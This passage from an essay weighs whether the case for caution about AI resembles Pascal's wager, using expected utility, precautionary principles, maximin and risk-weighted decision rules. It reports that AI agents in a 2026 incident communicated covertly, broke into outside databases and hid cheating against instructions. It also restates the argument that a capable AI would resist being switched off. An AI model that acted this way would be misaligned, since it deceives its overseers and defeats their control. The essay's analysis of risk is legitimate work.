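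The philosopher Adam Elga objects that imprecise probabilities let people turn down a guaranteed gain. Suppose someone puts the probability of a catastrophe anywhere from 10 to 90 percent. One bet wins her $15 if it happens and loses her $10 if it doesn't, and a second bet does the reverse. Together they pay $5 whatever happens. But each bet has an expected loss at some probabilities in her range, so under the cautious rule she refuses the first and then the second. She can avoid this by considering both bets together if she knows the second is coming, but a government that faces risks one at a time often won't know which ones are coming.

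Ambiguity aversion favors refraining in the running example only because the table gives refraining a known value of zero. Suppose the technology would have prevented a natural plague that would also cause a loss of 1,000, and its chance is somewhere between 0.1 and 12 percent. Refraining is then worth between −1 and −120, while launching is still worth between 8.99 and −91, so the same cautious rule now favors launching.

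## Is the case for caution about AI a Pascalian wager?

People who call the case for caution about AI "Pascalian" usually mean that its advocates multiply a negligible probability by an enormous loss and expect everyone to act on the product. Some arguments do fit this description. Someone might say, for example, that her work has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing human extinction, that the future could hold 10^23 people, and that nothing else she could do matters by comparison. But the description poorly fits the view that AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone and that the companies building it should slow down.

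| Feature | Pascal's wager | The usual case for caution about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Anything above zero | Often between 1 and 20 percent |
| Evidence and mechanism | None required | A proposed mechanism, incidents, expert opinion |
| Who gains by making the claim | Perhaps the Church | AI companies, on some accounts |
| Stakes | Infinite | Eight billion lives, sometimes future people too |
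| Cost of the precaution | An easygoing life | Delayed or lost benefits, of disputed size |
| Rival wagers | Other gods | Lives lost to delay, a rival country's victory |

### How large is the probability?

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that he put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists similar figures from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and from Elon Musk. Ten percent is slightly less than the chance of rolling a total of five with two dice. Someone who thinks Hubinger's estimate is ten times too high would still put the chance at 1 percent, a little more than the chance of flipping seven heads in a row.

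In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström denies making "Pascal's Wager-type arguments". He puts the risk of an AI catastrophe over the next hundred years close to 10 percent, a figure that the philosopher Toby Ord had suggested, and is wary of calling the chance "nonzero" because the word suggests "very small".

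If such estimates are much too high, the comparison with Pascal's wager might become fair, but probably only for probabilities below one in a million. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flight, yet airliners still carry a second engine, and pilots practise in simulators for losing one just after take-off. Fatal crashes from engine failure happen on fewer than one flight in a million, so any single drill or inspection has only a tiny chance of preventing one. Astronomers look for large asteroids, although the chance that one 10 kilometres across will hit the Earth is only about one in a million per century. A critic who thinks that airlines spend too much on safety is objecting to the price, and she needs the ordinary expected-utility calculation to make her case.

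In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before we can ignore it. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart, NASA's managers were aiming for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000 per launch, but the physicist Richard Feynman later found that the agency's engineers put the risk at about one in 100. For AI, Price suggests comparing the risk with that of commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one in ten million flights. He treats this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that threatens the human species.

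Price's limit does not account for the gain. In the launch table, a break-even probability of one in ten million means the loss is about ten million times as large as the gain. If AI would remove a one-in-a-million chance of an equally deadly plague, a limit of one in ten million would be too strict. Price also recognises that his principle could forbid almost anything if someone claims a large enough disaster, as Bostrom's mugger does. He answers that we have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm, and that the probabilities they give for AI are far from tiny.

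The comparison with Pascal therefore fails because the estimated probability is too large. It would fail even if the 10 percent estimates were ten thousand times too high, since the probability would still be one in 100,000. The comparison could still hold if the estimates have no evidential value.

### Evidence and mechanism

Häggström defends an argument that the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon had formalised to criticise it. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Its second is that an AI of any level of intelligence can have any goal. An AI with any goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, will probably achieve it better by acquiring resources and preventing people from switching it off, so a sufficiently capable AI could kill everyone without wishing to harm them.

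Müller and Cannon object that an AI better than people at every kind of reasoning would also be better at ethics, and so would see that it should not turn people into paperclips. Häggström replies that the AI would judge any proposed change of goal by the goal it already had. A paperclip-making AI would normally produce fewer paperclips if it switched to protecting ecosystems, so it would not switch. He concedes that this reply fails if there are objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent being would discover and obey. He doubts that there are, but he gives the idea some probability, which lowers the risk without removing it.

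This reasoning shows only that the probability of catastrophe is above zero, which is all Pascal required. Häggström's 10 percent comes from arguments he makes elsewhere. A plausible mechanism is a reason to investigate a danger, as it was when Teller asked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. But we cannot tell from the mechanism alone whether the chance is one in ten or one in ten million.

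Michael Vermeer of RAND thinks that nobody has filled this gap. In *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), he calls predictions of extinction "prophecies" because they all depend on untestable assumptions. He and his colleagues had studied whether AI might cause extinction through nuclear weapons, pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. They could not rule out any of these, but they found that whoever attempted one would have to overcome major obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor, who reposted their 2024 essay as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, consider the newer estimates no more rigorous than the old ones. They write that if they forecast an 80 percent chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would ask for the evidence before worrying.

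There is more evidence about AI than about aliens. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* describes the 2026 Hugging Face incident, named after a company that hosts AI models. AI agents communicated covertly through message boards, broke into outside databases and covered up cheating, all against their instructions. The essay is sceptical of extinction forecasts and finds little sign that the agents acted of their own volition, but it accepts that the incident is a reason for concern. An AI can cause harm without a will of its own. The essay recommends examining each pathway to catastrophe before quoting a total probability.

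To do this, Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, multiplies three quantities: the probability of a hazard, the value exposed to it, and how vulnerable that value is to the hazard. For example, suppose there is a 20 percent chance that an AI system escapes human control within ten years, and a 1 percent chance that such an escape kills everyone. The probability of extinction by this route is then 0.2 percent, and the expected loss is 16 million of the eight billion people now alive. The Hugging Face incident is evidence about the 20 percent, but much weaker evidence about the 1 percent, which is probably what Hubinger and Vermeer mostly disagree about.

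In its use of evidence, the case for caution about AI only partly resembles Pascal's wager. Researchers can test whether more capable systems break rules more often and whether safety training prevents this, whereas Pascal's reader could run no such experiment. Someone who would lower their estimate of the risk if the tests went well is not arguing as Pascal did, unlike someone who relies on the mere possibility of disaster and would keep the same estimate whatever the tests showed.

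### Do the people who warn gain by it?

Bostrom's mugger gets Pascal's wallet if Pascal believes him, which gives Pascal a good reason to doubt him. Critics see a similar motive in the warnings from AI companies. Axios reported that some people took Hubinger's statement for deliberate "fear marketing" because it came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. A slowdown could also help the leading companies financially. Talking Points Memo's *Trying to Make Sense of the AI Experts* notes that it would partly freeze their lead over competitors and let them spend less on costly research. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* accuses the industry's alarmists of wanting the public to accept AI as inevitable, so that people argue about how to build it rather than whether to build it.

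These motives make the warnings weaker evidence, but they don't make them evidence of safety. Suppose a reader puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent, and thinks an executive would issue a warning with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.6 if it were not. After hearing the warning, she should raise her estimate to

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6) ≈ 7.3 percent.

If the executive would have issued the same warning either way, her estimate should stay at 5 percent. A warning from someone who loses by giving it deserves more weight. Jacob Coxon, for example, quit as a researcher at Anthropic and said that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Other people gain by denying the danger, including investors who would lose money in a slowdown. Price advises setting aside attacks on the motives of people who raise an alarm, unless the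 attacks bear on their credibility.

Suspecting AI companies of self-interest is reasonable, and it is a good reason to want outside checks on their claims. But self-interest does not explain the views of academics with no financial stake in AI, and the suspicion does not weaken evidence that outsiders can check for themselves. In this respect, only people who offer mainly their own word as evidence resemble Pascal's mugger.

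### What is at stake, and what caution costs

In *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, Leben deliberately borrows Pascal's reasoning. He begins with a lawsuit that tried to stop the Large Hadron Collider from starting up, and asks how probable the destruction of humanity must be to outweigh an activity's benefits. He answers that we may ignore a risk below some threshold of plausibility, but that above it we should treat extinction as an infinite loss, which outweighs any finite benefit. He thinks that AI crosses the threshold and that the collider may not.

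This threshold has the same fault as other cut-offs for small probabilities, which is that a slight increase in a risk can take it from counting for nothing to outweighing a cure for every disease. If extinction were an infinite loss, a treaty that cut its chance from 10 percent to 1 percent would be no better than doing nothing, as with the ban on recombinant DNA research. A supporter of the treaty doesn't need Leben's premise, because the deaths of eight billion people would be a finite loss large enough to justify a great deal.

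Homeland Security News Wire objects that once extinction is on one side of the calculation, "almost any cost on the other side becomes tolerable", although the severity of an outcome is little evidence of its probability. We can test how far this is true by valuing each life at $1 million, a tenth of the figure that US agencies use, and counting only people now alive.

| Reduction in the chance of extinction | Most that it is worth paying |
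|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | $80 trillion |
| 0.1 percentage points | $8 trillion |
| One in a million | $8 billion |
| One in a billion | $8 million |

World output is a little over $100 trillion a year, so the objection is nearly right about the top row, but it is wrong about the others. A slowdown that cost 1 percent of world output for ten years would cost about $10 trillion and would be worth it only if it reduced the chance of extinction by at least 0.125 percentage points, so a person who accepts these stakes still has to ask how much the slowdown would reduce the risk. The objection is right again if 10^23 future people count equally, because then even a one-in-a-billion reduction in the chance of extinction is worth 10^20 dollars, about a million years of world output.

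A precaution that takes little effort, such as reading the safety card on an aeroplane, needs much less support. In *We're all going to die?*, a political scientist writes that even if the odds of an AI catastrophe are minuscule, the consequences are large enough to be worth discussing. This argument has the same form as Pascal's, but it recommends only that scholars of international relations spend some time on the subject, which even a sceptic can accept.

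The case for caution about AI resembles Pascal's wager if we treat the loss as infinite, and nearly does if we let the size of a vast future population decide every question. A case that counts only people now alive is different, because the drawbacks of a precaution can still outweigh its benefits.

### One person's share of the risk

In 2026 Jacob Tsimerman won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and announced that he was giving up mathematical research to work on AI safety. He then founded an institute to bring other mathematicians into the field. Gowers (2026) supports him in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, calculating that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million.

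The calculation uses the marginal probability, so it would give the same answer whether the total chance of extinction were 50 percent or 1 percent. The 0.1 percent must mean 0.1 percentage points, such as a fall from 10 percent to 9.9 percent. If the mathematicians removed only a thousandth of a 10 percent risk, the fall would be 0.01 percentage points, and the expected number of lives saved would be about 800,000.

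A chance of one in a thousand is not Pascalian, and eight million lives would justify a large programme. But Gowers's claim is conditional, and no one has measured how much mathematicians can reduce the risk. Estimates of the total risk don't tell us this. Tsimerman himself expects that a treaty to slow AI development would do far more than mathematicians can, at least in the short term.

Suppose one person contributes a millionth of the mathematicians' effect. She lowers the probability of extinction by one in a billion, which saves about eight lives in expectation. If she instead took an ordinary job and donated $1 million for bednets over her career, she would save 500 people at the $2,000 per life in Wilkinson's example. Donating for bednets therefore has the higher expected value, and she can reach this conclusion without a special rule against tiny probabilities.

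She could reverse the result by counting future generations. With 10^23 future people at stake, her one-in-a-billion contribution is worth 10^14 lives, and the bednets no longer matter. If she doubts that so large a future will ever exist and gives it only a one-in-a-billion chance, she still gets 100,000 lives. This is where the Pascalian worry returns. Both small probabilities are guesses, and she could be wrong about either by a factor of a million without having any way to find out. She may also have chosen her project because its estimate was the highest of many, in which case the estimate is probably too high. (Someone who picks the best-looking of a hundred uncertain projects tends to pick one whose value she has overestimated.)

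Wiblin, in *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either*, defends people in her position by comparing them with voters. Hardly anyone thinks it irrational to vote or campaign, although one person is very unlikely to change the result. Suppose ten million people vote in a close election, one vote has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding it, and the better government would be worth $1,000 to each voter. The expected benefit of one vote to all of them together is

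10,000,000 × $1,000 × 1/10,000,000 = $1,000,

which is a good return on an hour's effort. In an election ten times as large, the chance of deciding the result would fall to a tenth and the number of people affected would rise tenfold, so the benefit would still be $1,000. Wiblin argues that someone who works to reduce existential risk has both a better chance of making a difference and more to gain.

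The comparison with voting shows that a low probability alone doesn't make an act foolish. But a voter can estimate her chance from polls and past results. The AI researcher has no similar record, so the comparison supports the researcher only if she has some other reason to trust her estimate. She would also be giving up a career, while voting takes an hour.

She might reply, as with the 10,000 laboratories, that if a million people like her each ignored their own share, eight million expected lives would be lost. This is a good reason for a government or a foundation to fund the whole programme, since the funder decides for everyone at once. It is a weaker reason for her to join, because if the first thousand researchers solve the easiest problems, the millionth will contribute less than the average.

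### Wagers on the other side

Critics can answer a person who fears AI with other wagers, much as Diderot's imam answered Pascal. One such wager concerns the people who would die during a delay. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay means six million deaths that AI would have prevented. For this reason, Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. Six million is 0.075 percent of the world's eight billion people, so, counting only present lives, a year's delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. If AI has only an even chance of bringing such medicine, the threshold is half that.

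Another wager concerns the risk that a rival country will win the AI race. President Trump has used it in rejecting calls for a slowdown, saying "Whoever wins AI wins", according to nuclear-news' *Trump rejects AI giants' warnings of existential threat* (2026), which reposted a report by the Russian broadcaster RT. Suppose that slowing down would make China 20 percentage points more likely to take the lead, and that a Chinese lead would be 1 percent as bad as extinction. To be worthwhile, the slowdown would have to reduce the chance of extinction by more than 0.2 percentage points. If a Chinese lead would be half as bad as extinction, the threshold would be 10 points. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how bad losing the race would be, and Trump's slogan includes no estimate of that. The wager also depends on the winner being able to control what it has built.

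Leben argues that humanity might need superintelligent AI to survive some other threat, so extinction is also a possible result of not building it. He takes the idea from an Isaac Asimov story in which people rely on AI to save them from the slow death of the universe. Leben treats both extinctions as infinite losses and thinks they cancel, which leaves only the finite benefits of AI, such as an end to poverty and disease. He therefore concludes that we should build it.

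The cancellation fails for the same reason that Pascal's table cannot rank two gods. With finite losses, the two extinctions cancel only if they are equally probable. If building AI brings a 5 percent chance of extinction and never building it brings a 1 percent chance, building it adds 4 percentage points of risk, or 320 million more expected deaths. Most of the threats Leben has in mind are also very distant, so they are a reason to build superintelligent AI at some time in the next few million years, which is compatible with waiting for decades.

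Roko's basilisk is much closer to Pascal's original. As The New Republic recounts in a review of Robert Wright's book *The God Test*, a LessWrong user called Roko imagined a future AI, generally benevolent, that tortures for eternity everyone who failed to help create it. People who have heard of it would then have a reason to start building it now. But one could just as easily imagine an AI that tortures everyone who did help. No evidence favours either AI, and neither would have an obvious motive, because once an AI exists, punishing people cannot affect whether they build it. Someone who accepts infinite punishments cannot choose between the two stories, just as she cannot choose between Pascal's rival gods. If the punishments are finite, the reasonable response is to give both stories a negligible probability and ignore them.

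The other wagers do not cancel in this way, because we can investigate how much faster AI would produce medicines, how far behind China's laboratories are, and how much a slowdown would improve safety. These rival wagers make the case for caution incomplete, but they do not refute it the way the imam's reply refutes Pascal. An advocate who counts the danger of AI but ignores everything we might lose by slowing down makes the mistake that Diderot mocked.

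### Several catastrophes at once

AI is also not the only danger that people want money to prevent. Even if a slowdown in AI and defences against pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids were each shown to be worth their price individually, it would not follow that society should pay for all of them, as the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck proved in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015).

In their model, a catastrophe destroys part of society's consumption. Let w be the share of consumption that people would give up permanently to avert one particular catastrophe while the others remain, and let τ (tau) be the share that averting it would actually cost. Averting it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test if w is greater than τ. With relative risk aversion γ above 1, Martin and Pindyck define a benefit B and a cost K for each catastrophe:

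B = (1 − w)^(1−γ) − 1

K = (1 − τ)^(1−γ) − 1

Society should avert the set of catastrophes that makes the following ratio as large as possible:

(1 + the sum of all the Bs) / (the product of all the (1 + K)s)

The benefits of precautions add up, but their costs multiply because each new precaution takes a share of what society has left after paying for the earlier ones. Each further sacrifice also hurts more as society gets poorer.

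Suppose there are five possible catastrophes. For each one, people would give up 20 percent of consumption to avert it, and averting it would cost 15 percent. If γ is 2, B is 0.25 for each catastrophe, and dividing by (1 + K) is the same as multiplying by 0.85.

| Catastrophes averted | 1 + sum of the benefits | Share of consumption left | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.85 | 1.06 |
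| 2 | 1.50 | 0.72 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.61 | 1.07 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.52 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 2.25 | 0.44 | 0.998 |

Averting any one of the five catastrophes is better than averting none, so averting each would pass a separate cost-benefit test. But the best choice is to avert two, and averting all five is slightly worse than doing nothing.

The result depends on the precautions being expensive. If each cost 1 percent of consumption, averting all five would give a ratio of about 2.14, and society should do it. Extinction also fits the model badly, because it ends consumption instead of reducing it by some share. Even so, an advocate of a long and costly halt to AI development has to compare it with the other precautions that the same money could buy. The other catastrophes hardly affect the case for someone who asks only for better security at AI laboratories, because that would cost so little.

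## Precautionary and worst-case rules

To compare a slowdown in AI with other precautions, an advocate has to estimate how much each would lower the chance of a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can make such estimates for AI. Even if they are right, governments have to choose, and some decision rules would let them do so without probabilities.

### Maximin

Maximin is the rule that one should choose the act whose worst outcome is least bad. In the running example, the worst outcome is −1,000 for launching and 0 for refraining, so one should refrain. The answer would be the same even if the gain were a billion and the chance of catastrophe were one in a trillion.

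Maximin is far too cautious as a general rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives an example in which one option yields 7 in the first state and 6 in the second, while the other yields 15 and 5. Maximin favours the first option because its worst outcome is 6 rather than 5. But if the first state is known to have a probability of 99 percent, choosing that option means almost certainly giving up 8 for a small chance of gaining 1.

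Maximin also gives no help when a catastrophe could happen whatever one does. Suppose a laboratory's rivals could cause a catastrophe even if it refrains from launching, so the worst outcome is −1,000 either way. Launching and refraining then tie, even if refraining would cut the chance of catastrophe from 20 percent to 1 percent. A natural way to break the tie is to compare the next-worst outcomes, which are 10 for launching and 0 for refraining. This tie-breaker favors launching, even though a cautious person would want the laboratory to refrain.

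Some writers on precaution prefer minimax regret, the rule of choosing the act whose largest regret is smallest. An act's regret in a given state is how much worse its outcome is than the best outcome available in that state. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagines a lake that is dying for unknown reasons. Adding iron acetate might save it but would harm the animals that drink there. He values the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5.

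| | Only iron saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 | 7 |

Under maximin one should do nothing, and under minimax regret one should add the iron. Hansson thinks maximin gives the properly precautionary answer. Others prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to missed benefits.

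In the launch table, the largest regret is 1,000 for launching and 10 for refraining, so both rules favour refraining. But if the gain were 2,000, minimax regret would favour launching. With only these two states, minimax regret amounts to comparing the gain with the loss, as someone maximizing expected utility would do if she thought catastrophe as likely as not. So anyone who uses the rule because she has no idea of the probability of catastrophe is acting as if it were one half.

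### When every option might be catastrophic

In law and politics, worst-case reasoning usually appears as the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for action against a serious possible harm before anyone has proved it. Governments adopted a mild version in the Rio Declaration at a United Nations conference in 1992. It holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage, which leaves room for weighing costs. Scientists, lawyers and environmentalists who met at the Wingspread conference in 1998 wanted a stronger version that requires precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

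In 2002, the philosopher Neil Manson showed how to build versions of the precautionary principle from three parts: how bad the harm is, how much evidence of it is required, and what the remedy is, which can be anything from a ban to research on alternatives. The version he calls the catastrophe principle requires a ban whenever a catastrophe is merely possible.

The catastrophe principle has the form of Pascal's wager and is open to the same objection, the imam's reply. A ban on advanced AI might also lead to a catastrophe, such as a plague that AI would have helped to stop, so the principle forbids the ban as well as the technology. An advocate of the ban might object that the plague scenario is far-fetched, but she would then be asking for more than a bare possibility, and her own scenario of an AI catastrophe would have to meet the same standard.

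Stephen Haller welcomes the comparison with Pascal. In *A Prudential Argument for Precaution under Uncertainty and High Risk*, he argues that self-interest gives people a reason for precaution even if they are not convinced by the models that predict disaster. This could persuade someone unmoved by ethical arguments. But if an argument doesn't require confidence in the models, someone who fears the opposite disaster can use it too.

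A similar problem arises with much smaller harms. A regulator who holds back a new medicine until someone proves it safe leaves patients at risk from the disease it would have treated. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that every step, including inaction, creates some risk. He concluded that the strong form of the principle is "literally paralyzing" because it forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between.

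The philosopher Daniel Steel argues that a version of the precautionary principle has to be proportional. A review of his book *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews divides proportionality into consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that a version may not recommend both for and against the same precaution. Efficiency means preferring the less costly of the precautions that pass this test.

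Suppose launching an AI system has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and banning it has a 0.1 percent chance of leaving us helpless against a plague. If we act on every possible catastrophe, we have to reject both the launch and the ban, so Steel would discard that version of the rule. If we act only on chances of at least 1 percent, we reject only the launch. Suppose also that two years of tests would bring the danger from launching below 1 percent. By the efficiency requirement, we should then choose the tests over a permanent ban.

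This is a good answer to the charge of paralysis, but it makes the decision depend mostly on the standard of evidence. If launching had a 5 percent chance of catastrophe and banning had a 3 percent chance, only a standard between those two figures would give a consistent answer. Someone who chose 4 percent for that reason would just be comparing the probabilities. The standard could instead require a mechanism that experts take seriously, but both catastrophes might meet it.

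A rule that gives catastrophes special priority is also hard to reconcile with how people ordinarily behave. People fly abroad on holiday, although each flight very slightly raises the chance of spreading a pandemic. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson 2018) proves impossibility results for two versions of the principle. These results illustrate how hard it is to make either version allow any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods.

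### Gardiner's conditions, applied to AI

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner keeps maximin but restricts it to cases in which it seems reasonable. In 2006 he proposed using it only under four conditions, most of which he took from the political philosopher John Rawls:

- Nobody can know the probabilities, or any estimate of them is extremely insecure.
- The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
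- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The threats are realistic.

Gardiner thinks that buying insurance fits these conditions, and that disagreements about climate change are mostly about whether the conditions hold. *There is no core to precaution* argues that no single rule can capture what careful people do, and offers a handful of practices from navigation instead. But Gardiner's conditions are a useful test of whether the worst case should determine a decision.

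The probability of an AI catastrophe is probably insecure enough to meet this condition for using maximin, given how far apart the experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament remained. If such estimates are worthless, as some critics say, the condition is easier to meet, so their scepticism could support maximin. Someone who trusts an estimate of 10 percent doesn't need maximin, because expected utility already gives her sufficient reason to refrain in the running example.

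Whether the threat is realistic is harder to judge. The philosopher Hopster finds that scholars of precaution all seem to agree that a threat must be realistic to justify precaution, which excludes Pascal's mugger and Cargile's invented gods. The philosopher David Resnik would ask for scientific arguments that a threat is plausible, such as arguments from precedent or analogy, rather than a minimum probability. The threat from AI has some precedents, such as the Hugging Face incident, but none comes close to an AI killing everyone.

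This requirement is also in tension with the requirement that the probabilities be unknown, because evidence that a threat is realistic is usually also evidence about how likely it is. Both requirements can be met only if we know enough to dismiss a probability of one in 10^15 but not enough to choose between, for example, 0.1 and 10 percent. That seems to describe what many people know about AI.

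Human extinction is an unacceptable outcome if anything is. But maximin also requires the minimum it guarantees to be acceptable. One company with determined rivals cannot guarantee that nobody will build a dangerous system, so it has no safe option. The governments of all the countries able to build such systems might have one if they acted together.

The condition about gains causes the most disagreement. A healthy person who expects AI mainly to make her richer may care little about that gain compared with staying alive. But the promised gains also include cures and longer lives. A patient with a fatal cancer may care about a cure more than anything else, and a halt to AI might guarantee her nothing better than death within a year.

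The economist Jonathan Aldred interprets the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. This is plausible if the outcome is extinction and the gain is faster economic growth, but less plausible if the gain is lives saved, because deaths are part of what makes extinction bad.

A supporter of a halt can reply that it would only delay the cures, and that safer, more specialised AI might find many of them anyway. If so, the gain above the guaranteed minimum is fairly small. But she needs evidence about which cures depend on the dangerous systems and how long the halt would last. Gardiner's rule gives reasonable support to a joint halt by governments if safer tools can provide most of the benefits. It gives much less support to a permanent ban, and almost none to one company stopping alone.

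### Taking the risk again and again

Even a small risk becomes a large one if we keep taking it. This is the basis of the argument that Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, make about ruin, meaning a loss from which there is no recovery, like that of a gambler who has lost everything and cannot return to the game. If someone takes a 1 percent risk of ruin 100 times, and the risks are independent, the chance of surviving them all is

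0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

| Times taken | Survival with a 1 percent risk | Survival with a one-in-10,000 risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 23,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | practically none | 37% |

Taleb and colleagues conclude that we must treat ruin as inevitable wherever there is a genuine risk of it. They would apply the precautionary principle only where harm could spread through a whole system. In their view, cost-benefit analysis is good enough for a limited number of nuclear plants, because the damage from an accident stays local. They want severe limits on genetically modified crops, which they think could spread irreversible harm around the world.

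This restriction lets them answer the objection that a cautious person could never cross the road. A pedestrian who makes a fatal mistake doesn't cause everyone else to make it, and others may learn from what happened to her. They say that people can likewise learn from a local failure in innovation, but not from a global one.

The arithmetic is correct, but a risk of ruin is as bad as certain ruin only if people keep taking the risk and it does not fall fast enough. If the first launch of a technology has a 1 percent chance of catastrophe and each later launch has half the risk of the one before, the chance of surviving an endless series of launches is about 98 percent. For AI, much therefore depends on whether safety improves from one system to the next faster than the systems become more dangerous.

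Repetition doesn't show that expected utility gives the wrong answer either. If a successful launch gains 10 and a catastrophe loses 1,000, a launch with a 0.9 percent chance of catastrophe has an expected value of 9.91 − 9 = 0.91. A planned series of 100 such launches has only a 40 percent chance of survival, but its expected value is still about 60 if a catastrophe ends the series without cancelling the earlier gains. Someone who finds that series unacceptable should conclude that she set the loss too low, or that expected utility is the wrong rule for her. The example also gives her a reason to evaluate the whole series before agreeing to the first launch.

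Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin is infinitely bad because its effects last forever. This brings back the ties in Pascal's table. The Earth would face asteroids and exploding stars even without people, so every policy leaves some chance of ruin and therefore has the same infinitely bad expected value. They reply that nature's risks are practically zero, since life has survived for three billion years and "otherwise we would not be here". But our survival is only weak evidence of safety, because observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, as Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out in the case of colliders.

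"The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)" is more persuasive about what kind of precaution to take. The paper recommends removing the activity that causes a danger rather than adding something to control it, because any new intervention may create another danger. This advice favours cancelling the training of a dangerous AI system over building a powerful AI to defend us against other AIs, although a worldwide halt might also add something, such as inspectors and penalties. The paper is less fair to the other side when it compares defending modified crops as a remedy for famine to recommending Russian roulette as a way out of poverty. Hunger also kills, so judging the comparison requires an estimate of how many people the crops would feed.

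### Giving bad outcomes more weight

A cautious person need not consider only the worst case. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Buchak distinguishes two attitudes that could support worst-case reasoning. Ambiguity aversion concerns unknown probabilities, while risk avoidance means giving worse outcomes extra weight even when their probabilities are known.

Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility describes risk avoidance with a function r, which turns each probability into a weight between 0 and 1. To evaluate an act, one starts with its worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it, multiplied by r of the chance of doing at least that well. If there are only two outcomes, the value of the act is

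worst + r(chance of the better outcome) × (better − worst)

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p^2, a half chance of an improvement counts as only a quarter.

*Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak 2019) gives the example of someone choosing between law school and music school. She values a successful career at 1 in law and 10 in music, and failure in either at 0. Her chance of success is 99 percent in law and 10 percent in music.

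| | Expected utility | Risk-weighted, with r(p) = p^2 |
|---|---|---|
| Law school | 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 | 0.99^2 × 1 = 0.98 |
| Music school | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 0.1^2 × 10 = 0.1 |

Expected utility slightly favours music, while the risk-weighted rule strongly favours law. She is not simply avoiding the worst outcome, since failure is possible in both careers. If success in music were worth 100 to her, she would choose music after all. (This kind of caution is separate from relative risk aversion, which affects the utilities themselves.)

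Applied to the launch table with a 0.7 percent chance of catastrophe, the two rules disagree:

- Expected utility of launching: 0.993 × 10 − 0.007 × 1,000 = 2.93
- Risk-weighted utility of launching: −1,000 + 0.993^2 × 1,010 ≈ −4.1

Refraining is worth 0 on both, so the risk-averse person refrains. Her break-even probability is about 0.5 percent instead of 1 percent. In general, when the loss is much larger than the gain, using r(p) = p^k divides the break-even probability by about k.

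Reasonable risk aversion therefore changes the answer only when the probability is already fairly near the break-even point. Lowering that point from 1 percent to one in a million would require a k of about 10,000. Someone that cautious would value a 99.9 percent chance of winning $1,000 at about five cents, assuming each dollar is worth the same to her. Buchak thinks some attitudes are too cautious to be reasonable, and would say so of someone with these preferences who turned down a 98 percent chance of success in music.

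Repeating an ordinary gamble usually makes risk aversion matter less. Buchak compares a coin toss that pays $10 or nothing with a certain $4. A cautious person might take the $4 once, but over many tosses the gamble will almost certainly average close to $5 per toss. Repetition does not have this effect when a gamble can end in ruin, because there are no more tosses after a ruinous loss.

For climate policy, Buchak adds that when we choose for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should presume they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. We don't know how people in the future will feel about risk, so she thinks we should accept very costly limits on human activity to reduce even a fairly small risk of climate disaster. Unlike the catastrophe principle, her rule still counts those costs. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than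 delaying it?*, objects that her rule applies even if there is only a one-in-a-million chance that the person would refuse the risk. He would give cautious people extra weight without letting the most cautious possible person decide.

### If extinction is not the worst outcome

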